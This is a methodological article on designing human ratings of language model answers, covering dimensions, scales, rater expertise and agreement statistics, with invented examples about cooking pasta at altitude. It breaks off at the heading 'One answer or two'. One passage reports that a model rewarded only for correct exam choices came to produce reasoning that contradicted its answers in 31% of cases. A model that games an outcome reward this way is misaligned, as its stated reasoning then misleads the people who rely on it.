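# Human ratings of language model answers: designing the dimensions, using raters' reasons, and judging small differences

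## What raters judge and what accuracy counts

A language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to a request. People who build, buy or study these programs commonly measure how good the answers are in two ways. They can ask the program questions with known answers and count how many it gets right, or they can have people, called raters, read each answer and score it for qualities such as relevance or clarity. The two results can differ widely, though people who see them side by side tend to assume they measure the same thing.

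Researchers were asking people to judge computer-written text before the current language models existed. In *NLG Evaluation*, Reiter (2026) looks back over the field and finds no structured quantitative test in any of the 25 papers at its 1990 conference. By 2010, researchers who used human judges mostly had them score texts on a scale or rank several texts. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, reviewed 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025. Human evaluation still appeared in 43% of the 2025 papers, down from 51%, while 46% had a language model do the judging.

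### The terms

A *subjective rating* is a score that a person gives an answer using their own judgment, without an answer key. For example, a teacher might give an explanation of photosynthesis 4 out of 5 for clarity. *Accuracy* is the share of questions a system answers correctly, judged against known answers. A system that names the right capital for 45 out of 50 countries has an accuracy of 90%. Raters often score several qualities of an answer separately, and each quality is called a *dimension*. The five that matter here are relevance, interpretation (whether the system took the question as the asker meant it), domain knowledge, logic and clarity.

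Raters can judge answers in two ways. In an *absolute rating*, a rater scores one answer on a fixed scale, such as giving a piece of travel advice 3 out of 5. In a *pairwise comparison*, a rater picks the better of two answers to the same question, such as two summaries of one article, and can often declare a tie.

The two forms can leave quite different impressions of the same answers, because an answer can be preferred to the others and still fall short of what the reader wanted. In *Quantifying the Influence of Evaluation Aspects on Long-Form Response Assessment*, Kamoda, Asai and colleagues (2025) took 300 questions from an online forum for simple explanations and gave raters four answers to each, two by people and two by ChatGPT. When raters chose a favourite among the four, which is the same kind of judgment as choosing between two, they picked a ChatGPT answer 83% of the time. When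 they scored each answer for acceptability, only 54.5% of ChatGPT's more formal answers got the top mark.

*Agreement* is how consistently raters give the same answer the same score, often corrected for chance. If two raters give a 4 to almost everything, their scores will match most of the time, but the correction discounts most of those matches. A common corrected measure is Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kamoda and colleagues got 0.74. In *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP* (2025), five experts scored answers about company reports, and alpha for clarity stayed between about −0.07 and 0.12, although the average clarity scores clustered around 4 for every model. The experts gave similar scores on average but didn't agree on which answers were clear.

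The *halo effect* is the influence of an overall impression on the scores for separate qualities. For example, a rater who likes the easy style of a medical answer might also score it high for factual correctness without checking the facts. The definition goes back to the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson in 1977. Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, apply it to language models, where people may mistake text that reads easily for text that is true. They sampled 19 papers from leading medical journals and found that 9 used rating scales to judge whether a model's answers were factually correct and complete.

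### One question, two answers

In an invented example, someone asks whether pasta takes longer to cook high in the mountains, and why. According to the answer key, it does, because water boils at a lower temperature there.

One answer is correct but clumsily worded: "Longer, yes. Less air presses on the water up there so it boils already by 90 degrees or so, not 100, and in water what is less hot the pasta needs more time."

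The other answer reads smoothly but is wrong: "Pasta cooks faster at altitude. Because the air pressure is lower, water comes to the boil sooner, and the vigorous bubbling carries heat into the pasta more quickly. At 3,000 metres, expect to take two or three minutes off the time on the packet."

A rater who knows the physics might score them like this.

| | Clumsy answer | Smooth answer |
|---|---|---|
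| Relevance | 5 | 5 |
| Interpretation | 5 | 5 |
| Domain knowledge | 4 | 2 |
| Logic | 4 | 4 |
| Clarity | 2 | 5 |
| Mean rating | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Marked against the key | right | wrong |

Each of these scores is defensible. Both answers stick to the question and interpret it as the asker meant it. The smooth one is even coherent as an argument, if one grants its false step about bubbling. The rater caught the error and took marks off for it under domain knowledge, but the wrong answer still scored higher. A rater who had never thought about boiling points might have given it a 4 there as well, for a mean of 4.6. Someone marking against the key would ignore all of this, including the grammar, and check only whether the answer was "longer", which is correct, or "faster", which is wrong.

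Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested this contrast in an experiment. They had GPT-4 write deliberately flawed answers to 40 general questions. There were twelve kinds of answer, including some with false facts and some with bad grammar but no false facts. One of the false answers, to a question about coping with stress, recommended ten cups of coffee a day. Raters saw two answers at a time and chose the better one or called a tie. Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a larger gap between two ratings means the higher-rated side is expected to win more often.

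Raters hired online gave answers with several major factual errors an Elo rating of 1025 and ungrammatical but true answers 1015. Under the Elo formula, that gap corresponds to preferring the false answers about 51% of the time. A group of more highly educated raters put the same two kinds at 892 and 1108, which corresponds to preferring the true answers about 78% of the time. The second group made only 200 comparisons, spread over all twelve kinds of answer, so the exact figure deserves little weight. It is still believable enough that this group preferred the true answers and that the first group failed to separate false answers from clumsy ones.

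If people are asked to score an answer's "accuracy", their scores are still subjective ratings. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 people chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine, some correct and some not. Some participants also saw a label giving the chatbot's confidence or its sources. The labels couldn't change whether an answer was correct, but they had a small effect on people's first impressions, including how accurate they thought the answer was. The effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct.

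### When to ask people and when to use a key

For many questions, nobody can write an answer key. In *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) had 47 business experts write 413 questions from cases they knew first-hand. In one, the head of a German grocery chain must choose between opening 300 stores in Italy, entering a joint venture there, and investing at home while running a small Italian trial. A good adviser could probably defend more than one of these options. The quality of the advice depends on how well it handles the debt limit, the labour costs and the board's targets, and someone who knows the business has to read it to judge that.

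Some questions in technical fields also lack a single correct answer. Life cycle assessment adds up a product's environmental burden from raw material to disposal, and its results depend heavily on where the analyst draws the boundaries. Donaldson, Balaji and colleagues (2025), in *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA*, cite estimates for bioenergy that range from −56 to 163 grams of CO2 equivalent per megajoule, so they asked 17 practitioners to review the models' answers instead of marking them against a number. High-temperature superconductivity has some settled questions and some fierce disputes. Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models*, had physicists score whether an answer presented the rival views where specialists disagree. An answer key with one entry per question would have penalized answers that did.

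Readers need to judge explanations because whether an explanation is clear depends on who is reading it. The way to find out whether beginners can follow an explanation of compound interest is to ask some beginners.

An answer key works better than raters when a question has one right answer and a wrong one would do harm, as with a drug dose, a tax threshold or the year a law took effect. Marking against a key is quick and cheap, and it doesn't depend on how much the marker liked the prose. Raters are least reliable on these questions because many of them won't know the answer, and a confidently stated mistake gives them little reason to look it up.

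Answer keys and marking programs can also be wrong, and their errors can change a score substantially. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists recheck answers that had been marked wrong on six physics tests. One key gave the tension in a rope as √6/18 times a ball's weight. The model had written the weight divided by 3√6, which is the same quantity, but the marking program gave it no credit. Other questions left out an assumption or had a wrong key. After the corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol's score on one test rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The first score was a poor guide to what the model could do, although part of the rise comes from dropping flawed questions, since the second score covers only 116 of the original 202.

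Measured accuracy depends on the marking rule as well as the answer key. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), a program that accepted only exact matches rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of 26 wrong ones. A looser rule rejected only 19 correct answers but accepted 2 wrong ones. Anyone who reports accuracy should first read a sample of the answers marked wrong.

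A middle course for open questions is to list in advance what a good answer should contain. Arnal and colleagues had two experts independently score each answer from 1 to 5 on five dimensions and also check it against 5 to 10 points written by the question's author. For one answer to the grocery question, the first expert's five scores averaged 4.2 and the second's averaged 1.8, but on the checklist they gave it 2 and 1.5 points out of 8. This answer is an extreme case, but over the whole study the experts also agreed more about whether an answer contained particular things, such as a cost estimate, than about qualities such as how good its reasoning was. The correlation between two experts was 0.52 for the checklist and 0.29 for the scores.

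Researchers regularly use such ratings to compare current systems. Arnal and colleagues used more than 4,000 hours of expert time to rate six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In a smaller study, *There are significant differences among artificial intelligence large language models*, Álvarez-Martínez, Esteban and colleagues (2025) had 16 scientists score five models' answers to ten open questions from 0 to 10 for accuracy, depth, relevance and clarity. The averages were close, ranging from 7.15 to 8.41, so a reader has to decide how much a difference of a few tenths of a point matters.

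### Systems A and B

For 33 of the questions in the business study, Arnal and colleagues had each question's author write an answer, which other experts scored without knowing that a person had written it. The human answers averaged 4.33 out of 5 and Fable 5's averaged 4.04. On the checklists, the human answers got 94.9% and Fable 5's got 54.8%. The comparison isn't quite fair to the model, because the person who wrote each human answer had also written its checklist, and the study only included questions on which another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had met at most 60% of the checklist on average. Even so, a gap of 40 percentage points on the checklists went with a gap of only 0.29 points in the experts' scores.

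In an invented example, two systems, A and B, answer the same 100 questions. Like the pasta question, each has a known answer and some room to explain it. A gets 82 right and B gets 61, according to the answer key. Three raters, who see neither the key nor the systems' names, score every answer from 1 to 5 on each of the five dimensions. A rater's rating of an answer is the mean of these five scores, so each system receives 300 ratings.

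| Invented example | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 100 | 82 | 61 |
| Mean rating, 1 to 5 | 4.31 | about 4.21 |

The first puzzle is why the ratings are so close. B made more than twice as many mistakes as A (39 versus 18), and the raters read every one of them. Yet they rated the two systems a tenth of a point apart on a scale four points long.

The second question is whether that tenth of a point means anything. The gap would be this large if the raters had scored the two systems identically except for giving A one extra point on one rating in ten. With a different 100 questions or three different raters, the gap might have been 0.2 or zero, or B might have scored higher. Even if the gap held up, it might be too small to matter to someone choosing between A and B.

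## Writing the five dimensions and their score points

Raters gave each answer from systems A and B five scores, and the meaning of those scores depends on the instructions on the form. A rater who sees only the word "logic" has to guess whether sound reasoning from a false premise deserves a 5 or a 2, and three raters may guess differently.

The five names don't appear to be a published standard, so anyone who uses them has to define them. Researchers often skip that step. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, cites an earlier review of 478 questions that researchers had put to raters. The researchers hadn't defined the quality they were asking about in 279 of the questions, and hadn't named it in 98. They had used the word "fluency" for 15 different qualities. In papers from 2020 to 2025, Yang and colleagues still found 7,418 different wordings, which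 they tried to match to a catalogue of 111 standard criteria. Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025) present that catalogue in *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions* and warn that two studies can use the same name for a quality and still measure different things.

The word "correctness", for example, has different meanings in two studies. *CLARITY* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) had experts in law and medicine score it, and defined it as coherent reasoning, regardless of how precise the facts are. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) defined "logical correctness" as being factually accurate and addressing the input, and used a separate item, "logical robustness", for the reasoning. Anyone who matched the two studies' scores by name would be comparing reasoning with facts.

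### A wording for the form

Here is one way to word the five questions and their score points. Raters give a 2 or a 4 when an answer falls between two descriptions.

| Question to the rater | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance: does the text help with the question it sets out to answer? | Most of it is about something else. | The answer is there, among whole sentences that don't help. | Every sentence helps. |
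| Interpretation: did the system take the question as the asker meant it? | It answers a different question. | It answers the right question but overlooks a part or a condition. | It answers the question as meant, with every part and condition. |
| Domain knowledge: are the facts from the field right, and are the necessary ones there? | The facts the answer depends on are wrong. | The main fact is right, but a lesser one is wrong or missing. | The facts are right and nothing important is missing. |
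| Logic: if one grants the facts as stated, does the conclusion follow? | The conclusion contradicts the reasons, or there are no reasons. | The reasons support the conclusion, but a step is missing. | Each step follows, and together they lead to the conclusion. |
| Clarity: can the intended reader understand the answer in one reading? | The reader can't tell what it means. | The reader gets the point after rereading parts of it. | The reader understands all of it the first time. |

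Separate questions are more work than a single overall score, but they let a rater record that an answer is good in some ways and poor in others. In *MONAL* (2024), raters gave one score from 1 to 5, and the top score required extensive knowledge, logical structure and easy reading. An expert answer that is hard to read has no obvious score on that scale.

Separating the dimensions works only if raters count each fault once, under the dimension where it arose. Donaldson and colleagues included such a rule in their form for life cycle assessment. Reviewers checked the citations before scoring the explanation, so the form instructed them to judge the explanation "independent of whether the citations are correct". A pilot would need to test whether raters can follow a rule like this.

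### Relevance

Relevance covers digressions, padding and background that nobody asked for, but not whether the content is true. *SciEducator* (2025) uses a language model for scoring, instructs it to judge relevance "regardless of correctness", and scores accuracy separately against a reference answer.

Relevance is harder to separate from interpretation. Here is another invented answer to the question of whether pasta takes longer to cook high in the mountains, and why: "No, it's quicker. Water boils at a lower temperature up there, so the pan comes to the boil sooner." This is true of the water and contains no padding, but the asker wanted to know how long the pasta takes to cook. On the form above, the answer gets 5 for relevance and 1 for interpretation.

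Some raters will find it odd to give an answer to the wrong question full marks for relevance. The instructions in *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) instead define relevance as how accurately the response fits the intent of the prompt. That definition is reasonable if the form has no interpretation item, but if it has one, every misread question would lower both scores, and the two items would largely duplicate each other. If the word "relevance" keeps confusing raters, "focus" may work better.

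### Interpretation

Interpretation covers whether the system understood the request, including any condition the asker attached, but not how well it answered. For example, a system asked whether pasta takes longer to cook at high altitude might begin, "Yes, longer, because the water boils at a lower temperature", and then write three paragraphs about the history of pasta. That answer would score 5 for interpretation and perhaps 2 for relevance.

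Without this item, raters have to record misunderstandings under another item. Álvarez-Martínez and colleagues asked their five models to describe a real case of someone extracting a specific compound from farm waste. ChatGPT 4o summarized the literature but gave no case, and its grade dropped sharply on that question. Their form had no item for misunderstandings, so the scores alone don't show that the model misunderstood the task. In *OpenScholar*, Asai, He and colleagues (2024) had scientists compare answers to questions about research literature. One scientist complained that an answer spent half its length comparing two techniques when the question was about applying one to the other. Asai and colleagues filed the complaint under relevance, the nearest category they had.

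"Interpretation" can also mean reading supplied data or text correctly. In *ClickSight* (2026), a language model reads records of what students clicked in a learning program and judges whether they followed a particular learning strategy. These judgments are the interpretation, and the evaluation checks them against labels from separate detection programs.

In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) also use the word this way. They had five models write one sentence on what the speaker meant in each of 712 excerpts from interviews with mathematics teachers. For an excerpt that includes the words "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay", one model wrote that the speaker was describing extensive experience as an educator. The sentence is readable, but the human raters gave it an average of 2.22 out of 5.

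A form that labels a dimension only "interpretation" mixes the two meanings. Suppose a shop owner pastes in monthly sales of 80, 50 and 45 for January to March and asks which month had the biggest drop. The right answer is February, with a fall of 30.

- One system replies: "March, when sales fell from 50 to 15."
- Another replies: "March, with sales of only 45."

Two systems asked which month had the biggest drop in sales give the same wrong month. One understood the question but misread a number, while the other read every number correctly but took "biggest drop" to mean "lowest sales". A single interpretation score might well be 2 for both, although the two errors require different fixes.

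So whoever writes the form should either choose one meaning or use two items. Systems A and B answer questions that come without data, so an item on understanding the question is enough for them. Where the asker supplies a table or a document, "reading of the source" should be a separate item, and much of it can be checked against the source instead of left to judgment.

### Domain knowledge

This name can mean that the facts are right, or merely that the answer sounds like an expert wrote it. Here are two more invented answers to the pasta question:

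- "Longer: lower ambient pressure depresses the saturation temperature, which retards starch gelatinization."
- "Shorter: lower ambient pressure elevates the saturation temperature, which accelerates starch gelatinization."

The two answers use the same technical vocabulary, but only the longer cooking time is right. A rater who takes "domain knowledge" to mean expert terms will score them alike. On the form above, the correct answer gets a 5 and the other gets a 1. The correct answer would still score badly on clarity, at least if the reader is someone cooking pasta at home.

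The item therefore covers facts and leaves out vocabulary. Lin and colleagues defined their version, "professionalism", as whether the cited knowledge is correct and contributes to the reasoning. The second condition is useful because a true fact that adds nothing to the reasoning shouldn't earn points. *LalaEval* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024), a framework for a logistics company's chatbots, does include knowledge of the industry's terms, as well as its laws and companies. But its raters see a standard answer and give 0 out of 3 for any incorrect information, so a system can't earn points by using terms wrongly.

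That strict rule makes sense for a customer service chatbot, where one wrong statement about a price or a regulation can cause trouble. For a long explanation it loses a lot of information, since an answer with one slip would score the same as an answer with ten.

Raters who aren't specialists need some help with this item. *DEER* (2025) compared ways of instructing language models to score expert reports. Breaking the broad dimensions into many small items made the models' scores agree less with those of human experts. Agreement was highest when the instructions also described what a specialist in the topic would look for. The study tested language models as judges, but human raters with no background in the subject probably have the same difficulty, and a few lines of notes for each question take little time to write.

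### Logic

Logic measures whether the conclusion follows from the reasons, regardless of whether the reasons are true. Most people find this separation unnatural at first. An invented answer shows why raters need it: "It takes the same time. Water boils at 100 degrees at any height, and pasta cooks at a speed set by the temperature of the water." The claim about 100 degrees is false, so the answer scores 1 or 2 for domain knowledge. But the conclusion would follow if the claim were true, so the answer scores 5 for logic.

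An answer can also have correct facts and a correct conclusion but faulty logic, as in "Longer. Air pressure is lower in the mountains, so water comes to the boil sooner, and therefore the pasta needs more time." This answer deserves a 2 for logic because water coming to the boil sooner is no reason for pasta to need more time.

Real systems also give correct answers with faulty reasoning. Lin and colleagues trained a model on Chinese law exam questions by rewarding it only for choosing the right option. Its accuracy rose from 29.3% to 58.5%, but the share of answers whose reasoning contradicted the final choice also rose, from 7% to 31%. Of the 1,236 answers with the right option, 285 had reasoning that didn't match it, yet all 285 would have received full credit under an answer key.

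Naming a dimension without defining it is risky. On the evaluation page in *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input* (2025), experts score a model's critique of a paper for "logicalness", from 1 for least to 5 for most. An expert who spots a factual error in the critique can't tell from these labels whether to lower the score.

### Clarity

Clarity covers wording, order and sentence structure. It does not cover truth or relevance, and a friendly tone or neat formatting counts only if it makes the text easier to follow. The form should name the intended reader, since a pharmacist and a patient will disagree about what is clear.

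Definitions of clarity often include some logic. Álvarez-Martínez and colleagues defined it as ease of understanding plus logical structure, and Asai and colleagues included freedom from contradictions in their item for organization. If a form already has a logic item, contradictions belong under that item, and the clarity item should cover only whether the reader can tell what the text means.

*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) separates clarity from relevance and interpretation by showing the judge the response without the question. A judge who doesn't know the question can't mark an answer down for failing to address it. However, some good answers are only clear in context. For example, "Yes, about two minutes more" is a good reply to a question about pasta, but a judge who sees only the reply would find it baffling.

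A clear answer can be wrong, like the smooth pasta answer, or can misread what the speaker meant. In Han and colleagues' study, Llama 4 Scout averaged 4.86 for coherence (whether the sentence was clear and well formed) but only 3.25 for accuracy (whether it captured what the speaker meant). Command R+ averaged 4.17 for coherence and the same 3.25 for accuracy. These averages are rough because they cover only 12 sentences per model, but all five models scored higher for coherence than for accuracy, by 0.4 to 1.6 points.

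### A separate item for correctness

None of the five dimensions directly measures whether the final answer is right. Domain knowledge comes closest, but it is only one of five scores, and an answer can state correct facts and still reach the wrong conclusion, as the reply about boiling water did. Correctness needs to be rated as a separate item or, better, checked against an answer key.

*CLEV* (2025) gives human markers usable instructions for such an item. They see the question, one or more reference answers and the model's response, and mark the response 1 or 0. Synonyms and different sentence structures are acceptable. An answer that omits essential information gets a 0, even if the rest is accurate. Markers may look things up, but the reference answer remains the main basis for the mark.

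Where no answer key exists, a rater can still answer a yes/no question about errors, but the result is a subjective rating. Donaldson and colleagues asked such a question alongside their scores for accuracy and explanation, and the reviewers found inaccurate or misleading information in 37% of the answers. In the trial phase, some reviewers said that an accurate answer might still count as misleading because of its explanation or formatting. The form should therefore make clear whether raters are judging only if the final answer is right or if anything in the response is wrong or misleading.

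Their results also show a difference that a single quality score would have hidden. On the four-point scale, GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 averaged 2.76 and 2.67 for explanation, but 2.81 and 2.11 for accuracy. Gemma 3's accuracy average has a wide margin of error, so the true gap may be larger or smaller than 0.7, but the explanation scores alone would not have revealed it.

The correctness mark shouldn't go into the mean of the five dimensions, because good scores for other qualities could hide an error, as they did in the smoothly written answer about pasta.

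### The nearest published sets

Four published forms come fairly close to the five dimensions, but none matches them. The table shows where a rater using each form would have to score each quality. A dash means the form has no place for it.

| | Donaldson and colleagues | Asai and colleagues | Lin and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | instruction following (yes/no) | relevance | – | – |
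| Interpretation | instruction following (yes/no) | relevance | – | interpretive accuracy, nuance (of a supplied text) |
| Domain knowledge | scientific accuracy | – | professionalism | – |
| Logic | explanation | organization | correctness | coherence |
| Clarity | explanation | organization | readability | coherence |
| Scale | 1 to 4 | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 |

Lin and colleagues' set of dimensions is the best model for separating facts, reasoning and wording, although its names are misleading. It has no dimension for answers that wander or miss the question, which matters less for exam questions with fixed options than it would for the open questions people ask a chatbot. Donaldson and colleagues' form suits evaluations where the main concern is a well-explained error. Its explanation item covers both reasoning and readability, so a developer can't tell from a low score which to work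 on.

Asai and colleagues also score coverage, meaning how much of the relevant research an answer includes. None of the five dimensions measures this directly, which can be a serious gap. In their study, GPT-4o's answers averaged 4.63 for organization, 0.4 points above answers written by human experts, but scored 0.2 points below them on coverage, and the scientists preferred GPT-4o's answer to the expert's only 32% of the time. On the form above, raters lower the interpretation score when an answer leaves out part of the question, and the domain knowledge score when it leaves out a necessary fact. That is enough for short answers, but for literature reviews or medical advice, completeness should be a sixth dimension.

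Some fields need more dimensions. *CLExEval* (2026), a framework for clinical cases, has seven. It separates the accuracy of the diagnosis from the use of the patient's data, the depth of the justification and the quality of the communication. A doctor reviewing a system would want to know which of these had failed, but seven scores for each answer take longer to give and tire raters.

### How many points, and what they mean

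A scale should have as many points as its author can describe in words. For accuracy, *LLMEval* (2023) uses three stars, for completely wrong, partially correct and completely correct, and it's hard to think of a fourth. Álvarez-Martínez and colleagues scored everything from 0 to 10, but few people could write eleven descriptions of clarity that a rater could tell apart. CLExEval's scale runs from 0.00 to 1.00 in steps of 0.25, so it has only five points.

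Raters often disagree even on a five-point scale. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), two people scored each answer from 1 to 5 after half an hour of training, using a detailed scoring guide and a reference answer worth a 5. They gave the same score 52.2% of the time, differed by one point 30.7% of the time, and differed by more than one point 17.1% of the time. They mostly agreed on which answers were poor but often disagreed about which were very good. A comparison of two decent systems will produce mostly 4s and 5s, so the difference between a 4 and a 5 needs the most careful wording.

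A longer scale doesn't have to lower agreement. Spiliopoulou and colleagues used seven points for helpfulness, three for logical correctness and five for the other four dimensions. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, averaged 0.28 across all six dimensions and was 0.47 for helpfulness. Helpfulness may just be easier to agree on, so this result isn't a reason to use seven points. Scores from scales of different lengths also need converting before they can be averaged.

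Authors differ in how many score points they describe. Asai and colleagues describe all five, as does *YESciEval* (2025) for answers to scientific questions. *SciRAG* (2025) takes its dimensions from Asai and colleagues but describes only 1 and 5, so raters must decide for themselves what 2, 3 and 4 mean. Describing 1, 3 and 5 is a compromise that gives raters less to read than five descriptions but still defines the middle score.

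*Deep Academic Survey* (2026) adds some rules that would improve almost any form. Judges give a score only if the text meets that score's description. Before scoring, they must identify the best evidence in the text's favour and the text's most serious limitation. Length alone doesn't raise a score. Under the first rule, an answer scored on the form above gets at most a 4 if it meets the description of a 3 but not quite that of a 5.

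Donaldson and colleagues left out the middle point because they expected unsure reviewers to use it to avoid deciding. With four options, even a rater who finds an answer middling has to lean one way, and mood may decide which. Their labels reduced this effect. They labelled 1 "poor", 2 "average", 3 "good" and 4 "expert / better than human", so reviewers could still rate an answer as average.

A middle point does less harm if it has its own description and unsure raters can choose "cannot judge" instead. In *Thinking Inertia* (2026), people labelling the kind of reasoning in a text could choose "unclear", and they scored its relevance separately. Donaldson and colleagues had a category for citations that exist but that the reviewer couldn't access. Otherwise, reviewers would have had to call such a citation good or bad without having read it.

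"Cannot judge" makes most sense for domain knowledge, where many raters won't know enough to give a score. It makes little sense for clarity, because if a rater from the intended audience can't follow the text, that is evidence that the text is unclear.

The option does let lazy raters avoid work, and it can distort the averages. If raters skip the 30 hardest answers out of 100, the mean describes only the other 70. Reports should leave skipped answers out of the mean and give their number for each system. A milder measure is to ask raters first whether the topic is unfamiliar, somewhat familiar or familiar to them, as the instructions for *Report Cards* (2024) do. This keeps every score and lets the analyst check later whether raters who knew the subject gave different scores.

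For systems A and B, a five-point scale seems sensible, with descriptions at 1, 3 and 5 and a "cannot judge" box for domain knowledge and logic.

### A filled-in form

In this invented example, someone asks system B: "It's −30 °C outside. Will table salt melt the ice on my steps, and why or why not?" According to the answer key, it won't, because salt stops melting ice at about −21 °C.

System B replies: "Yes. Salt lowers the freezing point of water, so ice melts where the salt touches it, even in frost. Salt can irritate dogs' paws and damage plants. Some people prefer sand for that reason."

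| Item | Mark | Rater's note |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with the topic | somewhat familiar | |
| Relevance | 3 | Answers at once, but half of it is about dogs, plants and sand. |
| Interpretation | 3 | Right question, but ignores the −30. |
| Domain knowledge | 5 | What it says about salt and freezing is true. |
| Logic | 5 | The "yes" follows from the reason given. |
| Clarity | 5 | No trouble reading it. |
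| Mean of the five | 4.2 | |
| Correct, marked separately against the key | no | |

The rater gives the five scores without seeing the key, and someone else fills in the last line. The marks follow the form's descriptions, but the answer is useless to a person standing on icy steps.

The 5 for domain knowledge is debatable. The text doesn't show whether the system overlooked the temperature or didn't know that salt stops working when it is too cold. A rater who assumed ignorance would take the points off domain knowledge, and a rater who wasn't sure might take them off both dimensions. The instructions can settle this in advance with a rule that if the answer never mentions a condition in the question, the fault counts under interpretation only. If system B had written "even at −30 °C", the same mistake would have counted under domain knowledge.

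## Choosing the raters and the form of the judgment

The same form can produce different scores depending on who fills it in, whether they see one answer or two, and what they know about the systems. An evaluator needs to settle these choices in advance, because changing most of them later means collecting the ratings again.

### Who rates

The main choice is usually between crowdworkers, who do short paid tasks online, and experts in the subject. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) measured how much this choice matters, using a public collection of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six language models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts had judged each comparison.

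The two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1% of the comparisons. Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 comparisons where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts. The two groups still disagreed on 23.6% of these. In 9.2% of cases they named opposite winners, and in the other disagreements one group called a tie. These were probably the easier comparisons, so the groups may differ more on the others.

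Yet the experts and crowdworkers ranked the six models in the same order. Some disagreements helped a model and others hurt it, so they mostly cancelled out. Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed each model's win rate, roughly the share of its comparisons that it wins, by only −2.1 to +2.8 percentage points.

Shifts of that size won't reorder two models whose win rates are 11 points apart, like one neighbouring pair in the ranking. Another pair was only 0.8 points apart, and Jha estimates that it had a 38% chance of swapping places.

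A longer ranking is less stable because it has more neighbouring pairs, and they are usually closer together. If six models are spread evenly over the range Jha observed, neighbours are 4 points apart, and the chance that at least one model changes place is 28%. With ten models, the gap shrinks to 2.2 points and the chance rises to 86%. The 86% figure is a rough extrapolation that assumes each model shifts independently.

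Even with only two systems to rank, a different group of raters could reverse the order of A and B, because their ratings are close. The choice of raters is also likely to matter when the scores of individual answers are used, for example to find the ones that need fixing, however many systems there are.

Experts are most useful when they apply standards that others in their field share. *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) looked for such standards among 16 professors of contract law at 14 US law schools. The professors wrote short answers to 40 questions that first-year students might ask, such as whether someone who has promised $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race can withdraw the offer when the swimmers are halfway. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered the same questions.

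The professors then made 2,918 comparisons without knowing who or what had written the answers, each time choosing the one they would rather give a student. They preferred a system's answer to a colleague's about 75% of the time. They could also flag an answer as harmful to learning, and did so at an average rate of 3.5% for the systems' answers and 12.1% for the professors'. The professors had aimed to write each answer in three minutes or less, preferably without research, so the comparisons don't test how much contract law they know.

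When two or more professors judged the same pair of answers, one by Gemini and one by a colleague, they agreed about 77% of the time on policy questions and 65% on hypothetical cases. Salinas et al. compare these rates with the lowest agreement possible given Gemini's win rate, and conclude that the professors share a professional standard.

A harder test is to compare the observed agreement with that of two hypothetical professors who each pick Gemini's answer three times in four, regardless of the pair. They would both pick Gemini's answer on 56.25% of pairs and both pick the colleague's on 6.25%, so they would agree on 62.5%. By this test, the evidence for a shared standard is fairly good for policy questions but weak for hypothetical cases.

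Raw agreement rates always need to be compared with the agreement expected by chance. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, had ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists choose between two models' answers to questions in their fields. The experts agreed with each other 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen at random.

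### What laypeople can judge

Raters need expertise or an answer key to judge domain knowledge. One dietitian in Szymanski and colleagues' study called an answer misleading because carbohydrates alone don't necessarily raise the risk it described. Few readers without training would have noticed this. Laypeople can also overlook problems in how a system treats the asker. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) found that lay raters spotted only 60% of the cases in which clinically trained raters agreed that a chatbot had endorsed an upset person's view of events.

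A study that gives experts and laypeople different questions can make the laypeople look like worse raters than they are. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had five doctors and ten laypeople rate three models' answers to 30 medical questions from an online forum. The doctors' scores clearly separated the models, while the laypeople rated all three about equally well. But the doctors scored qualities such as medical accuracy, completeness and potential harm, while the laypeople scored ease of understanding, trustworthiness and how easy the advice was to act on. The laypeople may have given the models similar scores because their answers were equally easy to understand.

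The intended readers, who often aren't experts, are the best judges of clarity. In the same study, the ChatGPT answers that doctors scored higher for accuracy and completeness tended to be harder for laypeople to understand.

Leaving clarity off the experts' form also saves their time. In *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (2026), psychiatrists rated only accuracy, completeness and safety, because the researchers didn't want to overwhelm them with too many qualities. Someone else still has to rate clarity, and one reader isn't enough. In *Healthier LLMs* (2026), two reviewers independently assessed 100 answers about public health, and clarity and factual consistency were the hardest qualities to rate reliably.

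Laypeople can usually judge relevance and interpretation, since both depend on what the asker wanted to know, but they may struggle when they don't understand the question's terms. For example, a rater who thinks all diabetes is the same won't notice when a system answers a question about type 2 with advice for type 1.

Whether raters need expertise to judge an answer's logic depends on the subject. Anyone can follow a three-sentence argument about pasta. But if a legal argument over a broken promise never established whether there was a contract, a lawyer would notice, and most other readers probably wouldn't.

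### One answer or two

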